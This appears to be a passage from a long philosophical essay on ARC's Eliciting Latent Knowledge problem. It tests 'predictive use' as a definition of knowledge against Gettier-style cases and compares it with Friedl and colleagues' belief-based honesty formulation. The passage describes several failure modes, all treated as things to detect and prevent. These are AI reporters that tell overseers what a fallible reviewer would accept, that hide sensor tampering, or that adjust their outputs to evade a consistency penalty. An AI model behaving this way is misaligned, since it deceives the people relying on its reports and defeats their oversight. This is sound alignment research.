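Christiano doesn't explain the change in either work. A likely explanation is that he was now using the word "knowledge" for a different purpose. His definition of universality had to cover every computation and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it, so it could not rest on a term he was unable to define. ARC's report still doesn't define knowledge, but the contest between builder and breaker needs only examples that everyone would recognise.

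### Reasons a reader can supply

A SmartVault owner wants to know about her diamond, not the predictor's opinions. If the predictor wrongly thinks the diamond is safe, a faithful report of that belief will mislead her as badly as the human simulator would. Stating the problem in terms of knowledge reflects what she wants and affects how researchers judge the result, but it doesn't change the reporter's task. The reporter can't separate the predictor's true beliefs from its false ones, so under either description the best it can do is pass on the predictor's picture of the world.

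The danger that worries ARC also comes largely from what a capable model gets right. Christiano and colleagues think people would be in a very bad position if intelligent systems made important decisions without reporting basic facts they understood about the consequences. They imagine AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania when nobody can tell whether it is making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone. Such a scheme would require many accurate beliefs about engineering and about how people would respond, and a model that was badly wrong about drones would fail to build working ones. Mistaken models can do harm too. But if a predictor has failed to foresee a theft, the owner needs a better predictor, because better questioning won't reveal the theft.

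Finally, a test based on use lets researchers study what a network knows without first deciding what kind of mind, if any, it has. Philosophers call believing, hoping and fearing *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude towards a claim that may be true or false, and it is unclear whether a neural network has any. The AI that describes the world as changing fields might have nothing much like a belief that this is the same chair, yet its predictions could still depend on the facts that make it the same chair, and researchers can look for that dependence.

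This is a good argument for testing how a model uses a fact, but a weaker one for calling the result knowledge. On the usual view, whoever knows something also believes it, so saying literally that a network knows about tampering still credits it with a propositional attitude. Putting "know" in quotation marks leaves open whether the network has such an attitude, but Christiano's work on universality had already left that open while using the word "beliefs". If both words are used this loosely, "knowledge" mainly adds the requirement that the model be right.

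## Hard cases for defining knowledge by predictive use

Christiano and colleagues look for a feature that correlates with a fact and improves the model's predictions because of that correlation. We can call this *predictive use*. It is a convincing sign of knowledge in the cases they discuss, but they allow that a model might meet every criterion without really knowing the fact. Philosophers have spent sixty years finding such cases for other definitions of knowledge, and several of those cases have counterparts in the SmartVault.

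### Information that nothing uses

Seven months before ARC's report, Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, asked what it means, physically, for knowledge to build up in a region of space. If his robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology, he would want to know, whether or not it had acted on what it learned. He couldn't rely on its answers if it might be deceiving him, so he wanted a definition he could apply to its internal workings.

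One candidate definition was *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing's state reveals about another's. If learning the first state saves M yes-or-no questions in working out the second, the two share M bits. Flint imagines a computer that searches a shipping container with a camera and records an object's location in its memory. The memory then shares information with the object, as it should. But light from the object also strikes the computer's casing and disturbs its atoms, so the casing carries a trace of the object's location too. By this measure, the casing may count as knowing as much as the computer, and a rock orbiting the Earth would count as knowing an enormous amount about human affairs for the same reason.

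In the comments on Flint's opening post, a reader called duck_master accepted this, arguing that the rock does contain all that knowledge if we consider it as an arrangement of particles, and much less if we consider it as an ordinary lump of stone. Another reader asked how, in that case, knowledge could ever be absent. A third, Chris Leong, replied to Flint that particles represent a fact only within some frame of interpretation, though one could look for the simplest such frame.

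Flint then counted only the information held in a digital layer, such as the zeros and ones in a computer's memory. But by that measure, a computer that merely records everything it observes would know more than a person who forgets the details but builds models and acts on them. So he tried to define knowledge by its effect on action. Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a computer-driven go-kart that uses a camera to plan its way around a right-hand bend. If we freeze the world as the kart enters the bend and replace the bend with a left-hand one, the kart will drive worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend normally, because it has already committed to turning right. This shows that it had learned something about the original bend. A cruder kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap makes no difference to it.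 Adding a hard drive that records everything its sensors detect doesn't change that. By this test the recordings aren't knowledge, even though they contain more information about the track than the cleverer kart does.

Flint was happy with that result, but not with what the test implies about a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. If the ship sinks before anyone uses the map, no action ever depended on it, so under the test there was no knowledge. One commenter replied that the two cases should be judged the same way, because someone could retrieve the hard drive just as someone could have boarded the ship and looked at the map. The commenter suggested that the cases differ in how much computation it takes to get from the record to a decision about where to turn. Flint ended up wanting "knowledge" to mean information that is also ready for action, and admitted that this might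 stretch the word.

Predictive use handles the casing well because its causal requirement excludes accidental traces like this one, just as it excludes a count of a plan's steps that the forecasts don't use. This seems right, since nobody would accuse a reporter of concealing something the predictor had never worked out.

The map is a harder case, because its counterpart in the vault is the location of the diamond. Suppose the predictor works out that a thief will take the diamond while the camera plays a recording. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and the reporter says "yes". The footage depends heavily on whether the recording is playing. But once it is playing, the footage doesn't depend on where the diamond is, because it will show a diamond on the pedestal anyway. If the recording played and the thief failed to turn up, "yes" would be the right answer, but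 the footage and the predictor's loss would be the same. Working out that the diamond would be gone therefore did not lower the predictor's loss on this occasion.

One could instead compare this with a case that has neither a theft nor a recording. The forecast would then do much worse because of the recording, not the theft. The argument that the predictor must know about the tampering, because it could not otherwise have predicted the footage, doesn't extend to the theft either. Christiano and colleagues can still say that the predictor knows about the theft, since they don't offer the criteria as necessary conditions. They might point out that the same feature improves the predictor's forecasts whenever the camera is working. In practice, the owner can protect herself by asking about the camera too.

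### Useful falsehoods

A model can also predict well by assuming something false. Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to be messier than a Bayes net, and to use simple heuristics and different kinds of models for different situations.

Suppose the predictor assumes that every thief walks at 1.5 metres per second. The corridor to the diamond is 30 metres long, so it predicts that a thief will arrive after 20 seconds. Real thieves walk at 1.2 to 1.8 metres per second and take between 17 and 25 seconds. The assumption is false, but the predictor does far better with it than it would with no estimate of when a thief would arrive.

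The predictor can't know that all thieves walk at the same speed, because they don't, and the criteria exclude this assumption by requiring the better answer to be right in the real world. It is less clear how the criteria apply to general truths. An assumption that is the same for every input can't be correlated with anything, so a law of physics that the predictor has learned and always uses would also fail the correlation criterion. The criteria work best for facts that differ from one plan to the next.

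The predictor can still know things that it infers from the false assumption. Suppose the owner asks whether the thief will reach the diamond within a minute. The predicted arrival time reliably correlates with the real one and improves the forecast, so the predictor knows that he will by ARC's criteria. Some philosophers would once have disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes a proposal that nobody knows something they have inferred from a falsehood. That would be too strict here, because the thief is predicted to arrive with more than half a minute to spare. Similarly, a surveyor who treats the Earth as flat when she marks out a garden surely knows where the fence will go.

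But approximations are most likely to fail on unusual plans, which the owner most needs to ask about. A thief who crawls at 0.2 metres per second will take two and a half minutes to arrive. The predictor will get this wrong, so it doesn't know when he will arrive, and no reporter could extract the right time from it.

### Features that follow a side effect

In ARC's imagined Bayes net, a variable might stand for something as familiar as whether the diamond is in the room or as obscure as the voltage on a wire. Suppose that in training, the vault's system nearly always switches the camera to a recording by cutting into a cable, which makes the voltage drop. The predictor learns to expect a recording when it expects a drop. Later, the search finds plans that start the recording without touching the cable. In an invented set of 10,000 plans from each period, the numbers might be:

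| | In training | In later use |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with tampering in which the voltage drops | 990 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Plans without tampering in which the voltage drops | 10 of 9,000 | 10 of 9,000 |
| Chance of tampering, given a drop | 99% | 91% |
| Chance of a drop, given tampering | 99% | 10% |

For the 900 later plans that leave the cable alone, the predictor expects a live feed and forecasts the footage badly, so it clearly doesn't know about the recording.

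The 100 plans in which the voltage does drop are more difficult, but the criteria support saying that the predictor knows about the camera tampering and not only about the voltage. The voltage isn't visible on camera, and the forecast succeeds because a recording is playing. The feature's correlation with the recording therefore explains the low loss, and the predictor uses the voltage only as evidence of the recording. People often learn about one thing through another, as when someone knows from the smoke that there is a fire.

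Whether the predictor meets the criteria then depends on whether the correlation is "robust", and Christiano and colleagues don't say in which situations it must hold. The correlation was nearly perfect in training. In later use, a drop is still good evidence of tampering, but the predictor misses nine cases in ten. Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, warns against confusing high correlation in training with high correlation in later use. If a robust correlation must also hold in later use, we may not be able to tell in advance whether a model knows something.

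A reporter can also rely on something that only correlates with the right answer. According to *two challenges for elk*, an AI guarding a diamond might keep track of what a thief, a security guard or other possible observers think is happening. If the guard is usually right, a reporter could learn to answer from the AI's representation of the guard's opinion and do well until someone fooled the guard. The post also raises the possibility that several sub-agents jointly determine the AI's opinions and the reporter passes on those of just one that is usually right. It compares this to finding out what the US Senate thinks by asking Joe Manchin, a senator whose vote was often decisive at the time. Asking him works only while his vote decides the outcome.

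The causal criterion helps with the case of the guard. A feature that represents the guard's opinion lowers the model's loss because it helps predict how he will behave, whatever the camera is doing. Checking that the feature lowers the loss therefore isn't enough to show that it tracks the camera. If researchers could vary the state of the camera while keeping the guard's opinion the same, they would find that the feature tracks his opinion and not the camera.

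### Right by luck

Before 1963, a philosopher might have said that knowledge is true belief with a good justification. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gave two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but it isn't knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a much older example from Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage and happen to find real water under a rock at the same spot.

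Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that almost any definition of knowledge that adds a condition to justified true belief has counterexamples. To construct one, she starts with a justified belief that meets the extra condition but is false, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. This works unless the condition guarantees truth.

Her recipe also works on predictive use. It starts with a false alarm, in which the predictor misreads a harmless plan and expects a recording. It then adds an accomplice of the thief, unknown to the predictor, who has got at the camera and started a recording himself. The shadow will probably be still, so the forecast's expected loss is much lower than it would be on a live feed, because of the same feature that normally accompanies tampering. This meets every criterion, so if the reporter says that the feed is live, then by these standards the predictor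 knew that it was not.

Most philosophers would say that the predictor didn't know, because it was right only by coincidence. The criteria are therefore too generous as an account of knowledge, but they give a sensible answer about what a reporter should have said. The predictor's model of the vault included a recording, and a reporter that didn't report this to the owner was doing what ELK is supposed to prevent.

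### Nozick's sensitivity condition

ARC's counterfactual criterion resembles a condition that Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 to deal with cases like Gettier's. Demski applies his definition to ELK. On this account, a person S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

The third condition is *sensitivity*, and the fourth is usually called *adherence*. Dharmottara's travellers fail sensitivity, because they would still have seen the mirage and believed there was water even if there had been none under the rock.

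Nozick and ARC both ask what would happen if the fact were different. Nozick asks whether the belief would change, while ARC keeps the forecast fixed and asks whether it would do worse. If the accomplice had stayed at home, the feed would have been live, but the predictor would still have predicted a recording, so it fails Nozick's condition but meets ARC's.

Nozick's condition seems to handle that case better, but it causes trouble for any system that predicts effects from their causes. Demski imagines a predictor that sees someone push the first of a row of dominoes and knows that nothing will get in the way. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. Yet if someone intervened to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so its belief isn't sensitive. The SmartVault's predictor has the same problem with nearly all its forecasts. Even when it reads a plan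 correctly, it would still expect the recording if the recorder jammed. ARC's criterion avoids the problem because the success of the domino forecast depends on whether the last domino actually falls.

A well-known counterexample from Saul Kripke shows that a belief can be sensitive without being knowledge. In a case of Alvin Goldman's, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. Most people say he doesn't know this, since he could easily have been looking at a façade. Kripke adds that the façades are always green and real barns always red, which Henry doesn't realise. Henry's belief that he sees a *red* barn is now sensitive, because without the barn he would have seen nothing red there, but his belief that he sees a barn is still not sensitive. So Nozick's condition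 allows Henry to know that there is a red barn in front of him but not that there is a barn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most epistemologists now reject the condition.

Demski's own remedy is to read "would" in terms of conditional probability. We can then ask how likely the predictor is to expect the last domino to fall when it does fall, and how likely when it doesn't. On this reading, the third and fourth conditions together amount to a correlation between the prediction and the outcome, which is very close to what Fred Dretske had proposed.

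### Dretske's informational account

Dretske defined knowledge by means of information. As Jaeger (2004) states the definition, a subject knows that s is F if and only if she believes that s is F and the information that s is F causes or sustains her belief. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F, given r and what the subject already knows about s (call it k), is 1:

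P(s is F | r, k) = 1

Dretske added that the probability given k alone must be less than 1, so that the signal adds information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he explains that what a signal carries depends on a lawful connection with conditions at its source, not a mere coincidence.

Like Dretske's account, ARC's correlation criterion requires an inner state that correlates with a fact, and a causal connection. But Dretske looks at what produces the state, whereas Christiano and colleagues look at what the state contributes to the model's predictions. Dretske also requires belief, which ARC's criterion does not.

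Dretske requires a probability of 1, which is much stricter than requiring a robust correlation. This rules out the accomplice case, because a feature that sometimes gives false alarms never carries the information that a recording is playing. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) says the account appeals to epistemologists mainly because it promises a way past Gettier's problem. But by the same standard, a feature that is right 99 times in 100 doesn't carry the information either, even when it is right for good reasons, and features learned from data are seldom more reliable than that. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1 but didn't think the mistake was fatal to the general plan.

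A lower threshold has its own problems. If a probability of 0.95 were enough for knowledge, a predictor might know that the camera is playing a recording and know that the door is open, without knowing that both are true. If the two claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability of both is only about 0.90.

A probability of 1 is not always sufficient for knowledge either. John Williams and Neil Sinhababu describe a man who naps every day between four and five o'clock and checks his clock when he wakes. Today, unknown to him, the clock jumped ahead to five when it was four o'clock, and it has been running backwards since. He wakes at exactly half past four, which is also what the clock reads. During that hour the clock shows half past four only when that is the correct time, so its reading both causes his belief and guarantees that the belief is true. He meets Dretske's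 definition, yet he seems to have woken by luck at the one moment when the clock was right. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends accounts like Dretske's and Nozick's against this example.

A natural way to repair ARC's criteria is to require that the feature could not easily have been wrong. Ernest Sosa proposed such a condition, *safety*, which requires a belief to be true in all nearby possibilities in which the person holds it. The predictor that succeeded because of the accomplice would fail this condition, since he could easily have stayed at home. But it is hard to say which possibilities count as nearby, and Timothy Williamson, who rejects attempts to analyse knowledge, thinks we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can tell whether their belief is safe.

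### Justification and content

Predictive use shows that a model contains information about a fact and that this information affects what the model does, but not that the model has any justification. In this respect, a trained network is much like the frogs and dogs that Dretske wanted to count as knowing things without sophisticated reasoning. He didn't think the lack of justification was a loss, and he asked what an animal with a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs would gain from a justification for relying on it.

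Some philosophers also recognise a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we are planning a surprise party for Eugene and ask whether he knows about it, we don't care how good his evidence is. The SmartVault's owner is asking what the predictor knows in roughly this sense, so the lucky predictor seems to count as knowing for her purposes. Justification would matter more if she were deciding how far to trust its next answer.

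A definition of knowledge can't easily leave open what the model knows. Suppose the predictor has a feature that is high whenever the shadow on the vault floor is going to be still. A looped recording will make the shadow still, but so will a floodlight outside the window, even on a live feed. If floodlights are rare, the feature is robustly correlated with recordings and lowers the loss because of that correlation. The feature could mean "the camera is playing a recording" or "the light isn't moving", and its use in predicting the shadow doesn't determine which.

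Demski considers a theory on which a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event happens. This would let an observer draw conclusions from what someone says, but Demski concedes that it ties each statement to a cloud of probabilities instead of a specific meaning. ARC's criterion about language ensures that the reporter understands the word "live", but that doesn't determine what the predictor's feature represents. More detailed footage would help, because a recording and a floodlight affect other parts of the picture differently, and a predictor would predict those parts better with separate features for the two. But if two situations look identical on camera, the training task doesn't reward the predictor for distinguishing them.

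## The same problem stated in terms of belief, and where the verdicts differ

Lucky guesses and false alarms are problems for a definition of knowledge but not for a definition of belief, because a lucky or false belief is still a belief. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues restated ELK as the problem of training a capable agent that honestly reports its beliefs. They represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities and ask when an answer is faithful to those beliefs, without trying to settle what beliefs are.

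### The world and the agent's model of it

The probabilities come from a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net that also includes decisions, which an agent makes, and utilities, which score the outcome. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can see the variable at the other end when it decides. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an AI receives a question about the weather and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its decision is the answer. Another variable is whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can estimate it from them, but no arrow runs from sunshine to the answer. None runs from sunshine to the training score either, because the developers didn't see whether the sun shone and so can't score an answer by it.

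One diagram of this kind describes the world as it is, and a second describes the world as the agent believes it to be. Friedl and colleagues assume that both contain the same variables and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. If the report gives the wind speed as zero, the agent believes that the report gives zero, though it may suspect that the instrument has jammed. The diagrams can otherwise differ, even in which variables affect which.

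An answer is *truthful* if and only if the variable really has the value that the agent gives. This depends only on the world. An answer is *honest* if and only if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given its observations. If Pᴬ stands for probabilities in the agent's model and o for what it observes, then y is an honest answer to a question about the variable Y when, for every other value y′:

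Pᴬ(Y = y | o) ≥ Pᴬ(Y = y′ | o)

Friedl and colleagues prefer honesty as a target partly because any agent can achieve it. An agent with limited information can always give its best guess, even when that guess is false.

Two football referees illustrate the difference. Each relies on his linesmen's signals to decide whether a player is offside. The first trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. On this occasion they wrongly signal offside, and he gives offside. His call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second has perfect linesmen but is convinced that someone has bribed them, so in his model their signals depend on which team they want to win. A player scores from an onside position and the linesmen report it correctly, but the referee disallows the goal. His call is also honest and false, but he had all the information he needed and went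 wrong because his model was bad.

Neither referee fails ARC's test, since neither gave an answer that he knew was worse than another. The two approaches give different verdicts when a referee goes against his own opinion. Suppose the second referee wrongly thinks the goal was offside but lets it stand because he likes the scorer. He is dishonest, although his call is correct. He still doesn't fail ARC's test, because he can't know that "offside" was the better answer when it was wrong.

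### Best guesses and beliefs

Friedl and colleagues list four ways to interpret a question put to an uncertain agent: whether there is a value the agent believes is right, what its credences are, what value it expects on average, and what its best guess is. They adopt the last and note that each of the others would need its own definition of honesty. They prefer plain assertions to credences because assertions are conceptually clearer and language models mostly speak in them.

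But a best guess can be something the agent thinks is probably false. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.40 that the diamond is inside the SmartVault, 0.35 that it is in a robber's pack and 0.25 that it is out of the country. If asked where the diamond is, an honest agent answers "inside the SmartVault", the most probable of the three places. If asked whether the diamond is inside the SmartVault, it answers "no", because the probability that the diamond is somewhere else is 0.60. Both answers are honest by the definition, but they contradict each other, and an owner who asks only the first question will think her diamond is safe. Few people would say that the predictor *believes* the diamond is in the vault, so for questions with more than two possible answers the definition is about guesses rather than beliefs.

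Asking for credences would avoid this. Statisticians already have *strictly proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster expects the highest score if she states her real credences. These rules compare each forecast with what happened. Friedl and colleagues point out that a solution to ELK has to do more, since the trained agent must stay honest when it gets no reward for honest answers.

### When honest answers are also true

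Honesty would be enough for the SmartVault's owner if honest answers were always true. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are always true in suitable environments, provided the agent has enough information and is capable enough to use it.

The condition about information is called *knowability*. A variable Y is knowable for an agent if, whatever the agent observes, those observations settle the value of Y. In the true model, with probabilities P, every set of observations o that can occur must leave exactly one value y for which:

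P(Y = y | o) = 1

Dretske made the same demand of a signal that carries information. Here, though, the condition describes the agent's situation, not its state of mind. The second referee meets it because his linesmen are perfect, even though he doesn't believe them. The first referee does not meet it. Friedl and colleagues also define *guessability* and show that it is equivalent to this condition, though it looks weaker. It requires only that one value be the most probable given the observations, and that this value almost certainly be right every time. A referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time meets neither condition.

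The capability condition concerns how well the agent adapts. A *robustly capable* agent acts optimally under every change in its circumstances. If the weather AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements. Richens and Everitt, two of the paper's authors, had already shown that as an agent gets closer to this ideal, its model of the world gets closer to the true one.

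To prove the theorem, suppose Y is knowable, so the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1. The probability in the agent's model differs from this by an error that shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. Once the error is less than one half, the agent gives the right answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess. The honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones.

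An agent just past the threshold might give the right answer a probability of only 0.51. Its honest answer would be true, but most people would hesitate to say that it knew the answer.

The theorem also doesn't help much with the SmartVault, where few of the interesting facts are knowable. A plan may call for the camera to play a recording, but the recorder might jam, and a thief who plans to come might fall ill. If the footage so far and the plan don't rule such things out, even a perfect predictor will sometimes guess wrong. Moreover, the theorem covers only environments where the agent makes a single decision that doesn't change anything else its score depends on. An AI that only answers questions can meet that condition, but one that also operates the vault changes the room in which people judge its success. Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the underlying result to part of the wider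 class of environments where the decision does have such effects.

The strongest assumption is that the agent and the people questioning it share the same variables. This sets aside *ontology identification*, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, which Christiano and colleagues treat as a crucial part of ELK. In the worst case they consider, the model that predicts best has discarded familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge the gap and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model. Their definition would give the agent no probability to report. Under ARC's criteria, one could still look for a feature of the computation that tracks the fact and improves the predictions.

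Rewarding correct answers encourages honesty if the reviewer is infallible. A referee rewarded for every call that an infallible video review later confirmed would expect to do best by saying whatever he thought most likely. The impossibility results described earlier show that when the reviewer is fallible, training may instead produce an agent that says what the reviewer would consider true. For example, an engineer might label computer code correctly throughout training, and this agent would differ from an honest one only on later code with bugs too subtle for him to find. The argument hardly depends on the word "belief", since a fully capable agent has an accurate model of the world, and the proof contrasts giving the reviewer's answer with giving the answer that such a model makes most probable.

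### ARC's intended reporter and its test for failure

ARC's report already contains something close to the belief version. The direct translator, which is ARC's intended reporter, answers from the joint probabilities that the predictor has computed. These probabilities are credences, and they may be wrong.

One of ARC's proposals for telling reporters apart relies entirely on credences. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless but can corrupt nearby memory and, eventually, the camera. The predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering under these plans. A person who notices the memory access but doesn't see why it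 matters still puts the chance at 1%.

The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, and treats the two as independent. The human simulator starts from the predicted footage, in which the diamond looks safe about half the time. The person it imagines considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations for a safe-looking diamond, so the human simulator gives each a probability of about 25%. It almost never reports both together, though independent events with these probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising reporters for this negative correlation, but they also describe how a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by adjusting its probabilities to hide the correlation. The penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone actually tampered.

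ARC's test for failure depends on whether the predictor is right. The direct translator always passes, because its answers are false only when the predictor is mistaken, and in those cases the predictor doesn't know the right answer. But other reporters can pass too, since any answer is allowed when the predictor is mistaken or has no idea.

The consequences could be serious if "no idea" applies to a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a reporter passes on the predictor's view when the predictor is at least 95% sure and otherwise says what a person would say. The predictor considers 120 plans that all look fine to people. It gives 20 of them a 0.98 probability of tampering and the other 100 a probability of 0.7, and these probabilities are accurate. About 90 of the plans will involve tampering, but the reporter warns the owner about only 20. The reporter has answered dishonestly about the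 other 100 according to the belief version. Under ARC's test, it has failed only if a predictor can know about tampering when it gives it a probability of 0.7.

### A predictor that is 70% sure

For one of those 100 plans, the owner asks whether anyone will tamper with the camera, and the reporter says "no tampering". This answer is dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, whatever happens in the vault, because the predictor assigns tampering a higher probability than no tampering.

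The verdict under ARC's test depends on what actually happens. If the camera goes on showing live footage, which has a 30% chance of happening, "no tampering" is the right answer, so the predictor can't have known that it was wrong. If the camera plays a recording instead, the answer is false, and we have to ask whether the predictor knew that.

The shadow on the vault floor shows how hard this is to settle. As before, suppose the shadow stays still with probability 0.95 if a recording is playing and 0.05 if the feed is live. The predictor combines the two possibilities:

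0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

Averaged over what the shadow might do, this forecast has an expected loss of 0.42 nats if the recording is playing and 1.10 if the feed is live, so the predictor does 0.68 nats better if there is tampering. For the predictor that was certain of the recording, the losses were 0.20 and 2.85, a difference of 2.65 nats, which is about four times as large. Christiano and colleagues require the loss to be "significantly lower" in the real world but don't say how much lower.

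Someone who thinks the predictor knew could compare it with the earlier predictor, which ignored tampering and gave a still shadow a probability of 0.14 whatever the plan. That predictor would have had an expected loss of 1.88 nats on the same recording. Our predictor did much better because it accounted for tampering. Someone who disagrees could reply that the feed is live in three out of ten such cases. If a person put the chance of rain at 70% and left her umbrella at home, she took a foolish risk, but we wouldn't say she knew it was going to rain. Since reasonable people could take either side, the model did not *unambiguously* know, and there is no clear failure under ARC's test.

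The two versions give these verdicts when the reporter answers "no tampering":

| Predictor's probability of tampering | What happens | Belief version | ARC's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Tampering | Dishonest | Failure |
| 0.98 | No tampering | Dishonest | No failure |
| 0.70 | Tampering | Dishonest | Open to dispute, so no clear failure |
| 0.70 | No tampering | Dishonest | No failure |
| 0.49 | Tampering | Honest | No clear failure |
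| 0.02 | Tampering | Honest | No failure |

The belief version has the advantage that luck doesn't affect its verdicts. If the predictor is in the same state on two occasions and the reporter gives the same answer, the verdict is the same, whatever the thief does next. That makes sense for judging a training method, which has no control over the thief. ARC's test is closer to what the owner cares about, since nobody is worse off for hearing a true answer that the reporter gave for bad reasons. But a reporter that contradicts the predictor when the predictor is wrong may well also contradict it when the predictor is right, and the owner can't tell the two cases apart.

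The belief version has its own weakness when the probability of tampering is just below one half. For plans with the suspicious memory access, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, so its best guess is "no tampering", even though no sensible owner would approve a plan with that much risk. She can get a better answer by asking whether there was tampering if the footage shows a diamond. The chance then rises to about 99%, because tampering is by far the most likely reason for the diamond to look safe. In general, though, she needs the probability itself, and neither version requires the reporter to give it when answering a yes-or-no question.

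The reporter could avoid this by answering about one scenario at a time, drawn according to the predictor's probabilities, as Christiano and colleagues suggest. If the probability of tampering is 0.7, about seven scenarios in ten will include it. A direct translator will report tampering in those seven, while a human simulator may say "no tampering" in all ten. Each scenario either includes tampering or doesn't, so the seven wrong answers are clear failures.

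This works, but the reporter's answers are now correct only if they match a scenario that the predictor generated. Even if the camera in the real vault stays live, a reporter that reports no tampering in those seven scenarios has described them incorrectly. Used this way, ARC's approach requires the reporter to describe the predictor's credences accurately. The belief version would require the same thing if it used credences instead of best guesses.

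### What it takes to find a belief

Friedl and colleagues can say which answers are honest because they start with the agent's model already written down. They concede that an agent's beliefs may be latent for developers, who don't have such a model for a real network. Developers would therefore have to find the network's beliefs before applying the belief version of the problem.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes what researchers would have to find in a language model to say it has beliefs. Researchers can learn which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model can't collect a dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about one, but researchers can read and alter all of its internal workings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking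 for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output. They give four standards for counting such a tag as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*, which means that the tags should mostly be right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Because beliefs can be false, Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only that they be reasonable. They decide against it because reasonableness is much harder to test, and because true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, would explain why a model performs well. They compare the method to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and leaves her views on monetary policy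 until later. Researchers would likewise start with true beliefs and look for systematically false ones once they had a reliable method.

Accuracy isn't enough, because many other properties correlate with truth on any set of questions that people can answer reliably. A tag might mark what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online. Classifiers trained only to be accurate have done badly on sentences containing "not". The human simulator has the same advantage as these other properties, because a feature that tracks what people think will look accurate wherever people are right.

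*Coherence* requires the tags to be roughly consistent, or to roughly obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. A tag should stay the same when someone rephrases the sentence, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Combinations of sentences joined by words like "and" should also have tags. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers, since they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. But tags that track many things other than the model's own beliefs would also be coherent, such as tags that track what most Westerners believe. In the memory-access example, the direct translator and the human simulator both give coherent probabilities.

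*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the tags to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This standard matters most for ELK, because it would let researchers test a method on questions they can answer and then rely on it for questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that current models don't meet it. Marks and Tegmark found that truth seemed to correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity even for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is there for researchers' convenience, and they expect better tools to make it easier to meet. A model without uniform tags might still track the truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in a sense, but there would be no single representation to read.

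*Use* requires the model to rely on the tags when it decides what to output. In one of their examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then alter the model's internal activity to move the tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence it was using the tag. A general test is difficult because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims, and true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for telling them the truth.

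### Two lists of requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements of accuracy and use closely resemble ARC's demand for a feature whose correlation with the fact lowers the model's loss. They similarly want true beliefs to explain good performance. A researcher might well test either pair of requirements with the same experiment, altering the feature and checking whether the model does worse.

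Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart among the seven criteria. ARC uses consistency checks to choose between reporters, not to decide what the predictor knows. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has a feature that is high when the camera is going to play a recording, which it uses to forecast the shadow, and another feature for the position of the door, stored in a completely different way. Nothing in the network represents the combined claim that a recording is playing and the door is open. Nothing marks claims as true or false in general either, because the predictor produces video and doesn't have to assess sentences.

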